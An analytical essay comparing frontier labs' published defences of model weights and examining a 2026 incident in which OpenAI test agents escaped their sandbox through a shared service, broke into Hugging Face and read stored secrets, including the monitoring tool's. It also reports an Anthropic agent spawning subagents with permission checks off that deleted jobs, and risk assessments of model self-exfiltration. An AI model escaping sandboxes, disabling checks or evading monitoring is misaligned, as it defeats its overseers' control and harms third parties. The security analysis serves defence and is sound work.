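### Why a low limit is hard to set

Any limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, and a system that serves customers sends out a lot of it. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in the example above. A thief who controlled the serving machines could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies, and a limit strict enough to stop this would also cut off paying customers.

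A research cluster has no customers, so its limit can be much lower. But some very large files still have to leave it, since a finished model must be copied to the machines that serve it, and researchers may need to move checkpoints or training data between sites. The lab therefore needs exceptions to the limit. Network traffic from an authorised transfer of a model looks much like traffic from a theft, and a thief who can use an exception doesn't have to wait 83 days.

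These difficulties probably explain why Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time", which implies that they were not yet low enough in May 2025. In a shorter announcement of the same measures, Anthropic promised to keep working on the limits and on defenses against more sophisticated insiders. In the full report, it also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, but did not say how many there were.

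Anthropic first benefited from the work of setting limits on outbound traffic, which required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also sees the limits as preparation for a time when weights may have to stay on networks with no outside connection, a measure OpenAI had treated with more skepticism.

### Ten controls against a stolen login

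In February 2026 Anthropic published two reports that cover weight security in nearly identical words. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* is mostly about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine the company's work, but an appendix lists the ten "most notable" kinds of protection for weights. The 2025 report had listed most of these briefly. The new descriptions are detailed enough to show what would happen to someone who tried to use an employee's login.

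A thief might start with a fake login page, but this fails if the employee uses a hardware key, because the key works only with the genuine site's address. The thief might instead steal a login token. Anthropic accepts logins to systems with weights only from devices it manages and has approved. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources requested from outside approved network locations, so a token copied to the thief's own server should be useless there. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts.

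OpenAI's 2024 post did not explain how it stopped thieves from reusing stolen tokens, and this is a reasonably complete answer. The thief's best remaining option is to work from the employee's own laptop, where the allowlist may block malicious software and automatic monitoring may flag odd behaviour. If the thief reaches the weights, a cloud rule prevents anyone from writing them to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and the bandwidth limit slows any other transfer out over the network.

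Anthropic is careful to say that the programme "attempts to implement" defence in depth and that making stolen tokens useless is a goal. It now says it leaves out states and sophisticated insiders because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had argued instead that a state would gain little from the model. The newer reason is more candid and more worrying, because it would still apply to a model that a state badly wanted.

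### From required controls to goals

The second February document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the whole company and was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February. Version 3 changed what ASL-3 means. Earlier versions set out both general goals and lists of required controls, but Anthropic now considered those lists "overly rigid". For security, the remaining goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", with the same attackers out of scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current by July, has an appendix of "notes" on the levels.

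Dropping the lists has some merit, because attack methods change quickly and a company that has to satisfy an old list may spend money on the wrong things. But the old version gave outsiders a few things to check, such as the share of employees working on security, while "highly protected" is a judgement Anthropic makes about itself.

The company-wide report also considers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might try to copy its own weights to an outside server and keep running there. Limits on outbound traffic would slow the model as they would a human thief, and Anthropic suggests that employees might notice a job using an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. Even so, Anthropic rates its weight security as only a "weak" factor against this danger. It gives a "moderate" rating both to its monitoring of the model's behaviour and to the lack of any sign that the model would try to escape.

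Anthropic also argued that an escaped Opus 4.6 would probably not do catastrophic harm, partly because the model would struggle to pay for its own computing power. It even suggested that catching the model in an escape attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

### Stronger models and the August report

By April 2026, Anthropic was using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a risk update on the model, Anthropic repeated the ten controls and added that Mythos Preview sometimes received "relatively sensitive internal access", which made it more likely to expose sensitive data. Anthropic also admitted that the sandboxes used in training and testing might sometimes have configuration errors that would let an attacker as capable as the model escape. It was increasingly using Mythos Preview to look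 for such errors, which works only if the model reports what it finds.

The next company-wide report came out in mid-August and ran to 186 pages. It covers events up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is, says the weight-security appendix again lists ten controls. This time Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats and did not identify the six, so the public cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits are among them. Anthropic had said that some outside reviewers would see the text redacted from its February sabotage report.

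Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days remained out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers. It expected the problem to get harder because new computing sites come from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defences. Anthropic's other safeguards add to the pressure, since stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

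The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic told the news site Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release them. A model that never serves customers could in principle have a much lower bandwidth limit than one that does. thezvi was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and saw no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little harm.

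An incident on one of Anthropic's clusters gives some reason to doubt how well detection works. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

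Anthropic says that newer controls would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, but that its monitoring still misses some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters. Those gaps matter for the bandwidth limits, which rely on someone noticing a slow theft. Such a theft would be harder to notice than deleted jobs, because an agent or intruder who copied a few gigabytes a day would leave everything in place.

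In a separate incident in April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a software flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about the breach. They did not reach the weights, and bandwidth limits could not have stopped them because they used the model through a connection meant for outsiders.

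### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

Anthropic had already decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort to harden its systems that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. One reason was that Mythos was now good enough to attract "well-resourced attackers". These presumably include the states that ASL-3 does not cover, so Anthropic seems to have been preparing for them without claiming it could stop them.

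As part of this work, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI had described the same rule for its research clusters almost two years earlier. The change implies that at least some of Anthropic's clusters had previously allowed outgoing connections unless a rule forbade them. On those clusters, a thief who stayed below the bandwidth limit could have sent data to their own server. With both controls, the thief has to find an approved destination they can use and send the weights there slowly.

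Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but did not say how many remain. Such standing access qualifies the 2025 description of two-party control, in which employees' access to weights always expires. An account with standing access to a system that holds weights may not have permission to read them, but an intruder who takes it over is much closer to reaching them. Automated accounts are especially hard to restrict because a program that loads a model many times a day can't wait for a person to approve each request.

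The effort overlooked the places where outside companies test Anthropic's models. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. Limits on its own clusters could not have restricted traffic from someone else's machines. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to use sandboxes with no internet access by default and to check before every test that the connection is closed.

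## How do the labs' published accounts compare?

Most other large developers describe their security in a frontier safety policy, a public document about how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. Twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All except Naver, a South Korean company, covered the security of model weights. The passages on security are mostly a paragraph or two long, and they deal more with which models need protection than with how people get access to the weights.

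### Google DeepMind

Of the large developers in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, measures its security on RAND's scale. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each dangerous level of capability has a recommended level of security:

- level 2+ for models that could add to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation
- level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress
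- level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI

Google published this version in April 2026, and it was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google previously recommended only level 2 for the first group.

Level 2+ is Google's addition to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, roughly the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, sandboxes for untrusted input, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries, and round-the-clock incident response. These measures would help Google avoid hiring a thief or catch one, but none would stop an employee with access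 from copying a file.

Google mentions measures "designed to prevent unilateral access" only at level 3, so the measures it lists for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon don't include an approval rule like OpenAI's. Google may well have such a rule already, since it says its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels.

Google DeepMind follows the goals of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND warned against treating the lists as a compliance standard, but it leaves outsiders with no list for checking a claim of "level 3". Google can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other companies secure similar models to the same degree. If every lab used that rule, the least careful lab could set the standard for all of them.

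Google's defence is that strong security does little good unless the whole field adopts it, because a thief who can't get Google's model may take an equally capable one from a competitor. That is a fair point when rivals have equally capable models, but it doesn't excuse a lab that is ahead of them.

Google accepts that states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but recommends only level 2+ security for one. It argues that defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt, so stronger security would not be worth the harm to innovation. Anthropic says it leaves out the same attackers because it can't yet stop them. Google's argument is weaker now that AI models have found flaws in widely used cryptography, which organisations need years to replace.

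The reports on individual models add little. Google DeepMind's 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has one paragraph on protecting weights. That paragraph lists categories such as physical security, access management and threat detection, but names no attacker or RAND level. Google had concluded that the model reached none of the framework's critical thresholds, so the framework recommended no particular level for it. The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, control of AI systems and trusted access. None of these headings refers to stored weights, so if the report describes how Google protects them, it does so under another heading.

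Google has explicitly claimed to meet a RAND security level once, in August 2025, when it said it had put SL2 security in place, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a critical essay in the newsletter of the website AI Lab Watch. The critic found the claim "totally credible" but thought SL2 too low for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, because criminals could steal such a model and publish it, or a more capable thief could steal it first and then sell it or store it carelessly. Google's case for level 2+ argues only that the people who would gain most help with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model themselves, which does not address resale.

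### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft rates its models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as METR quotes it, promises that high-risk models will be protected against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". That again resembles the aim of RAND's SL3, although the passage doesn't use RAND's scale. Microsoft says it will encrypt the weights, give only core research, safety and security teams access to them, and simulate thefts, with outside testers "where appropriate".

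Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth for critical-risk models. It acknowledges that security practices for such models need further work and investment. The wording suggests that Microsoft had not yet built these protections, or at least not for all the systems that would need them.

Amazon gives more technical detail than any developer except OpenAI and Anthropic. Its training machines use Nitro, Amazon's hardware and software for separating customers' workloads from one another and from Amazon's staff. The clusters run in isolated networks. To work with a model, employees must belong to the right permission group and log in from a company-managed computer with a hardware token.

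Amazon also encrypts saved checkpoints and keeps the keys in a separate service backed by certified hardware. An intruder who copies a checkpoint from storage gets an unreadable file, but a hijacked job could still have it decrypted, as with OpenAI's key management. Amazon allows "local, temporary copies" of model data for experiments if they are encrypted. If "local" includes laptops, this falls short of RAND's SL2, which keeps weights on servers, but "local" could equally mean the disks inside the cluster.

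Amazon describes its defenses against theft in detail, but in the passages METR quotes it doesn't say which attackers it expects them to stop. It also doesn't claim to meet any RAND security level.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, limited access to high-risk models to a core research team and access to critical-risk models to a small number of experts. Meta promised to protect critical-risk models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could reject a control because of its cost even for its most dangerous models. Security for moderate-risk models depended on how Meta planned to release them, which made sense because Meta released the weights of its Llama models. The passage doesn't specify which attackers the security should stop or which RAND security level it should meet.

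Meta's position changed in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark and now had the weights of a leading model to keep secret. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as proprietary and a clean break from Llama, though Meta still planned some open models. On launch day, Meta announced a "more rigorous" policy to replace its old one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

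Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which the company's AI Security Team helped write, concludes that Meta's safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. That conclusion covers only people who use the model through Meta's service, so it doesn't address what someone could do with stolen weights.

xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, made the boldest claim. In August 2025 it said its security was "sufficient" to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Taken literally, this includes any criminal syndicate. In the passage METR quotes, xAI describes no control that would support the claim. It mentions measures against distillation, but those protect the service that customers use.

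*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls xAI's claim "very implausible", since few technology companies are that secure and even Google doesn't claim to be. The critic also cites a report from the same day that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. That leak involved customers' data, so it is weak evidence about the security of the weights. The stronger objection is that xAI gave no reason to believe its claim. xAI has since adopted a new framework, effective 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

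### Chinese developers and open weights

None of the twelve companies on METR's list was Chinese. As of December 2025, then, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had no published policy of this kind to check for an attacker or a RAND level. We can infer little about their actual security from this, because METR counted only one kind of document, and a company may describe its controls to regulators or customers instead.

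These three companies have also released the weights of many of their models, and there is no point in slowing down the theft of weights that anyone can download. They still have reasons to secure their clusters, because a thief could get a head start by taking a model before its release, or could take a model that the developer never intended to release. Training methods and data may also remain secret after the weights are public.

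Developers of open models also need to guard against tampering. If an intruder altered the weights shortly before release, for instance by adding a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, everyone who downloaded the model would get the altered version, and the developer couldn't recall it. The policies in METR's comparison deal mostly with theft, though Google's also covers unauthorised modification.

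### The accounts side by side

The entries below for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI come from the passages on weight security that METR quoted in December 2025. A dash means there is no mention of the control in the statements compared here, though the company may still have it.

| Developer | Controls named | How weights are accessed | Limits on outbound traffic | Hardware protection | Insiders | Physical security | Independent testing | Attacker level claimed | Gaps admitted | Date |
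|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Entra ID, Kubernetes roles, gVisor, AccessManager | Several people approve; access expires | Blocked except to approved destinations | Called for in 2024; promised for new data centres | Approvals; insider-risk programme | Called for in 2024 | Unnamed consultancy; SpecterOps | – | Exceptions to the rules | 2024–25; design revised August 2026 |
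| Anthropic | More than 100, including program allowlists | Second person approves; access expires | Rate limits; blocked by default since 2026 | Login keys | Covers only those without access to weights | Considered as a route of attack | Unnamed auditors; penetration tests | Most non-state attackers; untargeted state attacks | Targeted state attacks; insiders with access; incomplete monitoring | May 2025 to August 2026 |
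| Google DeepMind | Background checks, sandboxes, threat hunting | Access management; hardened interfaces | A goal at level 3 | – | Dedicated team, as an example | Listed without detail | Penetration tests; testers not named | Level 2+: well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders | Limited benefit unless other labs do the same | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Encryption, access lists, layered controls | Core research, safety and security teams | Physical limits likely for critical-risk models | Tamper-resistant workstations likely for critical-risk models | Covered for high-risk models | – | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Protection of critical-risk models needs more work | Quoted December 2025 |
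| Amazon | Nitro, isolated networks, encryption | Permission groups; hardware tokens; managed computers | Firewalls; traffic logs | Nitro; certified key storage | – | – | – | – | – | Quoted December 2025 |
| Meta | Limits on access | Core team, or a few experts | A goal | – | – | – | – | – | Only what is "commercially practicable" | Quoted December 2025; replaced April 2026 |
| xAI | Measures against distillation | – | – | – | – | – | – | Motivated non-state attackers | – | August 2025; replaced June 2026 |

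OpenAI and Amazon mostly describe security mechanisms, while Google, Meta and xAI mostly state goals. Microsoft does some of each. Anthropic is unusual in that it both lists attackers and describes how some of its controls work, so a reader can ask whether those controls are enough to stop those attackers.

Microsoft and Google seem to promise more protection against insiders than Anthropic does, but neither defines an insider in these passages. Anthropic's definition lets readers see how much of the problem it leaves out, because it excludes insiders who have or can get access to weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it could not have met the old version. It also argues that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders too, since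 an outsider can hack an insider. Anthropic's later controls against stolen logins address part of this concern.

Numbered levels are no easier to compare than words. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has four security levels. At its level 2, state-sponsored groups and organised criminals should be "highly unlikely" to get the model weights. RAND's SL2 is meant to stop professionals making only a moderate effort. A claim to have reached "level 2" would therefore be far stronger on G42's scale than on RAND's.

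The developers also differ over when a model needs protection, which matters a lot on a research cluster. Google's recommended security applies to further development as well as release. Google says it assesses models during development "as appropriate", but its full assessment of a new model comes before the first release to outsiders, so a model might pass a threshold some time before anyone confirms it.

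OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by METR, requires "appropriate security controls" while a High-capability model is still in development. The framework doesn't define "appropriate", but this requirement narrows the gap that OpenAI's rule on safeguards leaves before release.

### Outbound traffic in seven accounts

Suppose an intruder finds a 2-terabyte set of weights on a cluster and tries to send it to a rented server abroad. OpenAI's clusters, as the company described them in 2024, should block the connection. Anthropic's clusters should also block it since the 2026 changes, with the rate limit as a second obstacle.

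Amazon has firewalls and says it also keeps netflow data and DNS logs. Netflow data records which machines exchanged traffic, when and how much, so a transfer of 2 terabytes to an unfamiliar server would stand out. DNS logs record which internet addresses the machines looked up, and can expose a thief who hides small pieces of data in the lookups. A person or an automatic system has to act on these records to stop a theft, and Amazon doesn't say how quickly that happens or whether its firewalls block unknown destinations by default.

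Microsoft wrote that future critical-risk models will "likely" need a physical bandwidth limit to slow an intruder down. Anthropic already has bandwidth limits in place, but it is less clear than Microsoft about what enforces them.

Google says level 3 may include measures to prevent exfiltration, and Meta promised protections against it. Neither company says whether these would block the connection, slow it or only record it. xAI's passage doesn't cover this kind of theft separately, and the closest it comes is its general claim about non-state attackers.

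All seven companies could truthfully say that they "protect model weights from exfiltration", because the phrase covers blocking a connection, logging it for someone to review the next morning, and planning protections for a future model.

### What certificates cover

Companies often list certifications as evidence of good security, most commonly ISO 27001 and SOC 2. For ISO 27001, an international standard, an auditor checks that an organisation has a working system for identifying and managing security risks. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on controls that the company itself has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

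The company chooses the scope of both. A lab could obtain a SOC 2 report that covers its chatbot and the service businesses use to access its models, but leaves out the machines on which it trains new ones. The report would be accurate and useful to a bank that wants to know what happens to its customers' data, but it would provide no evidence about the security of unreleased weights. In June 2024 OpenAI was still exploring compliance schemes for its research environment, so a product certificate from that time should not reassure anyone about its research clusters.

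The scope of a security audit is often hard to see from outside. An ISO 27001 certificate states in a sentence or two which activities and sites it covers, but companies usually keep the list of controls they chose to apply private. They normally share a full SOC 2 report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public just sees a logo on a web page. Readers with access to the report can check whether the system description includes the research cluster and whether the auditor left out any suppliers, such as the cloud provider.

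In Amazon's account, the service that holds its encryption keys is certified under FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment that includes protection against physical tampering. This certification is relevant because anyone who stole the keys could read the encrypted checkpoints. But it covers only the equipment that protects the keys, not the researchers' permissions, the code they run or the memory of the machines that hold the decrypted model.

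Even a certificate that covered the cluster would not show how well the lab could stop a thief. An auditor might confirm that the lab reviews everyone's access every three months, as its policy requires, without asking what a thief could do between reviews.

### Does more detail mean better security?

Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public the most about their controls, followed by Amazon. This order may partly reflect how secure the labs are, because a detailed account gives some assurance that certain controls exist. Specific statements are risky to fake, since employees, auditors and testers can contradict them. By contrast, NVIDIA's policy promises "rigorous security protocols" for the weights of frontier models, a claim that would be hard to prove false.

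The published record gives much less assurance about companies that publish little. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on the security of unreleased models, puts frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3. If that is right, companies that disclose very different amounts have broadly similar security. A single judgement about the whole group can't show that their security is equal, but it is evidence against the large differences the table might suggest.

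Differences in candour explain some of the pattern. Anthropic has the longest entry under admitted gaps, and Amazon and xAI have none, but this doesn't show that Amazon and xAI have fewer gaps. Scoring the labs by the weaknesses they admit would reward labs for not disclosing them.

Some of these passages exist because California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. A few general sentences and several pages can both count as a description, so the law doesn't explain the level of detail. When Google raised its recommendation to level 2+, it added examples but didn't commit to any of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, calls the new level an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

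Marketing probably explains much of the detail in Amazon's account. Amazon sells Nitro and its key management service to other companies, so describing how they protect its own models also advertises them. The account can still be accurate, and it may be easier to check because many customers use the same products and outside researchers can examine them. But Amazon has more reason to write about the parts it sells than about, say, how it monitors its own researchers.

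The accounts are also different types of document. OpenAI's 2024 post was a technical description for people interested in security, whereas Google's framework is a policy about many kinds of risk. Google says it protects its models with the same security infrastructure as its other services, and the framework links to a separate description of that infrastructure. Comparing only safety policies will therefore make Google look more secretive than it is.

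## What did the July 2026 incident show about OpenAI's published design?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under cybersecurity testing got out of their isolated environment through a shared internal service and broke into systems at Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step.

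The incident only partly tests the design OpenAI described in a June 2024 post. The post covered OpenAI's training clusters, whereas these agents worked in an environment for running model-written code, and OpenAI may have changed much in the two years since. The agents were also trying to pass a test rather than steal model weights. Still, they had to get past a sandbox, a restricted network and a monitoring system, much as someone stealing weights from a training cluster would.

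### Six weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unusual agent behaviour, including internet access that the rules did not allow | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test could continue |
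| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service; investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw; restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data |
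| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

The monitoring worked. On 27 June, the day after agents took administrator control of the shared service, the tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly identified the source. They advised letting the test continue, and OpenAI's account doesn't explain why. Perhaps hacking looked normal to them, since the test measured how well a model could hack.

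The July responders fixed the flaw they knew about but treated the problem mainly as a damaged service. They didn't realise that agents in separate tests had been working together, or how long some had been getting online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

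Agents set off the alert on 19 July when they turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its part in the incident from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's service in their evidence.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Some of the secrets belonged to the monitoring tool, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder with those secrets might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

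OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products. Its statement doesn't mention unreleased weights or algorithmic secrets, which the 2024 post prioritized and which matter most to readers interested in the research clusters. The omission isn't evidence that agents took either.

### Why a blocked network can still leak

In 2024 OpenAI described a network that blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. A rule of this kind seems to have worked against direct connections. On 9 July an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the shared service, which had permission to go online.

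That service was partly a security measure, because it supplied jobs with software packages so that they did not have to contact public package sites directly. Research jobs are often useless if they can't install software, so OpenAI had to give them some way to get packages.

A firewall controls which machines may connect to each other. If its rules let a job contact a service, and let that service contact the internet, then only the service's own software keeps the job offline, by fetching what it is supposed to fetch and refusing everything else. If a flaw lets the job misuse the service, the job can reach the internet through connections the firewall allows. The security of a network that denies outside traffic by default therefore depends on every service it permits, including services that those services can reach.

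The risk that a job gets out grows with the number of services it can reach. If it can reach *n* services, and each independently has a probability *p* of containing a flaw the job could use to get out, the chance of at least one way out is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, that is about 10% for five services and 33% for twenty. The 2% is invented, and the true figure depends on the attacker's ability to find flaws.

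Agents are well suited to finding such flaws because they can keep trying after most people would give up. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these tests, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded in the attack failed, but the agents needed only a few to work. They also used zero-days, which RAND had treated as a reason to build more independent layers of defense against state attackers.

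Other parts of the 2024 design look weaker in hindsight too:

- OpenAI had used private links to keep storage traffic off the public internet. Its 2026 report lists private links among the possible indirect routes out, and responders deleted some of them on 20 July.
- OpenAI had said that gVisor protected some higher-risk jobs, without saying which. On 20 July it required a small virtual machine around every job in the affected environment, which implies that some jobs had previously run with less protection.
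- OpenAI had described giving each job only the permissions it needed. In the environment where the incident began, many jobs had the same access to the shared service, so a method that worked for one agent could work for others.

On 19 July, the agents also exploited an operating-system flaw that was already public. Faster patching might have stopped that step, but not the earlier ones that relied on unknown flaws.

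We can learn little from the incident about AccessManager or the rule that several people must approve access to weights. Those controls apply to people who request access, and the agents never had to request it because they started inside jobs that OpenAI had already authorised.

The 2024 post didn't list the internal services that jobs could reach or specify which of them could access the internet. Without those details, even a close reader could have had only a general worry about approved destinations and couldn't have identified this particular danger.

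### The August redesign

OpenAI announced a new design on 18 August and described it more fully in the technical report. The design assumes that an attacker may take over any one job, service or machine, possibly through a flaw nobody knew about. It is meant to keep a single takeover from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

High-risk or untrusted code written by models must now run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Unlike an ordinary container, a virtual machine doesn't share the host machine's kernel, so an agent that compromises the virtual machine's kernel normally needs to exploit another flaw to reach the host.

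OpenAI is putting two separate layers of network isolation around the sandbox, one at the sandbox itself and one in the wider cluster. If each layer had a 5% chance of failing against some attack, and the failures were independent, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. But if one administrator account could switch off both, the second layer would add little protection against someone who had stolen that account. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, since it is adding controls to stop jobs and hijacked services from changing their own network limits.

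OpenAI is also cutting back the services that jobs share. It removed the package service from the affected environment and says it will isolate, restrict or replace others. High-risk jobs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, though some can use a service that provides stored copies of web pages. Other research jobs can get permission to fetch live pages, case by case. These exceptions are sensible, but each adds a permitted service whose software must be secure.

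The 2024 post described no limit on how much data could leave. The new design detects unusual volumes of data on approved connections, which might expose someone using them to copy weights. But unlike Anthropic's bandwidth limits, detection doesn't slow the copying while staff decide what to do.

OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to continuously attack the research environment and look for weaknesses. A one-off test soon goes out of date because engineers keep changing the cluster's software and settings. The August report covers plans as well as finished work, since it lists these tools under "Changes made" but describes several as still in development, along with a system for quickly halting tests across the company.

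### Thirty minutes to raise an alarm

OpenAI's most specific promise is about monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which review the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

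The second half of the rule may matter more than the first. On 27 June, staff had an alert and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have needed a conclusive reason to continue. If OpenAI had applied the rule to alerts from its ordinary security tool as well as its model monitors, a team working to the same deadline on 19 July would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets.

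OpenAI monitored many training runs before the incident, but it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task) and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools.

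OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make the monitors for its retrospective review better at spotting such behaviour. A new kind of attack would be a harder test. The 30-minute clock also starts only when the system surfaces something, so it doesn't limit how long an attack can go unnoticed.

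### What the changes cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to the new environments. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

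Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers (inference means running a model to produce output). The total computing needed for training rises by less than 20% if some of it goes to unmonitored work. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between jobs.

Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated that investigating the incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That excludes staff time and delayed research, which may well have cost more. Not all of these costs were due to the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also had to prepare for Astra's cyber capability.

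These drawbacks help explain why a lab might tolerate a risky shared service for years. A package service saves researchers time every day, but the lab sees the benefit of removing it only if someone attacks.

### Three accounts of the same intrusion

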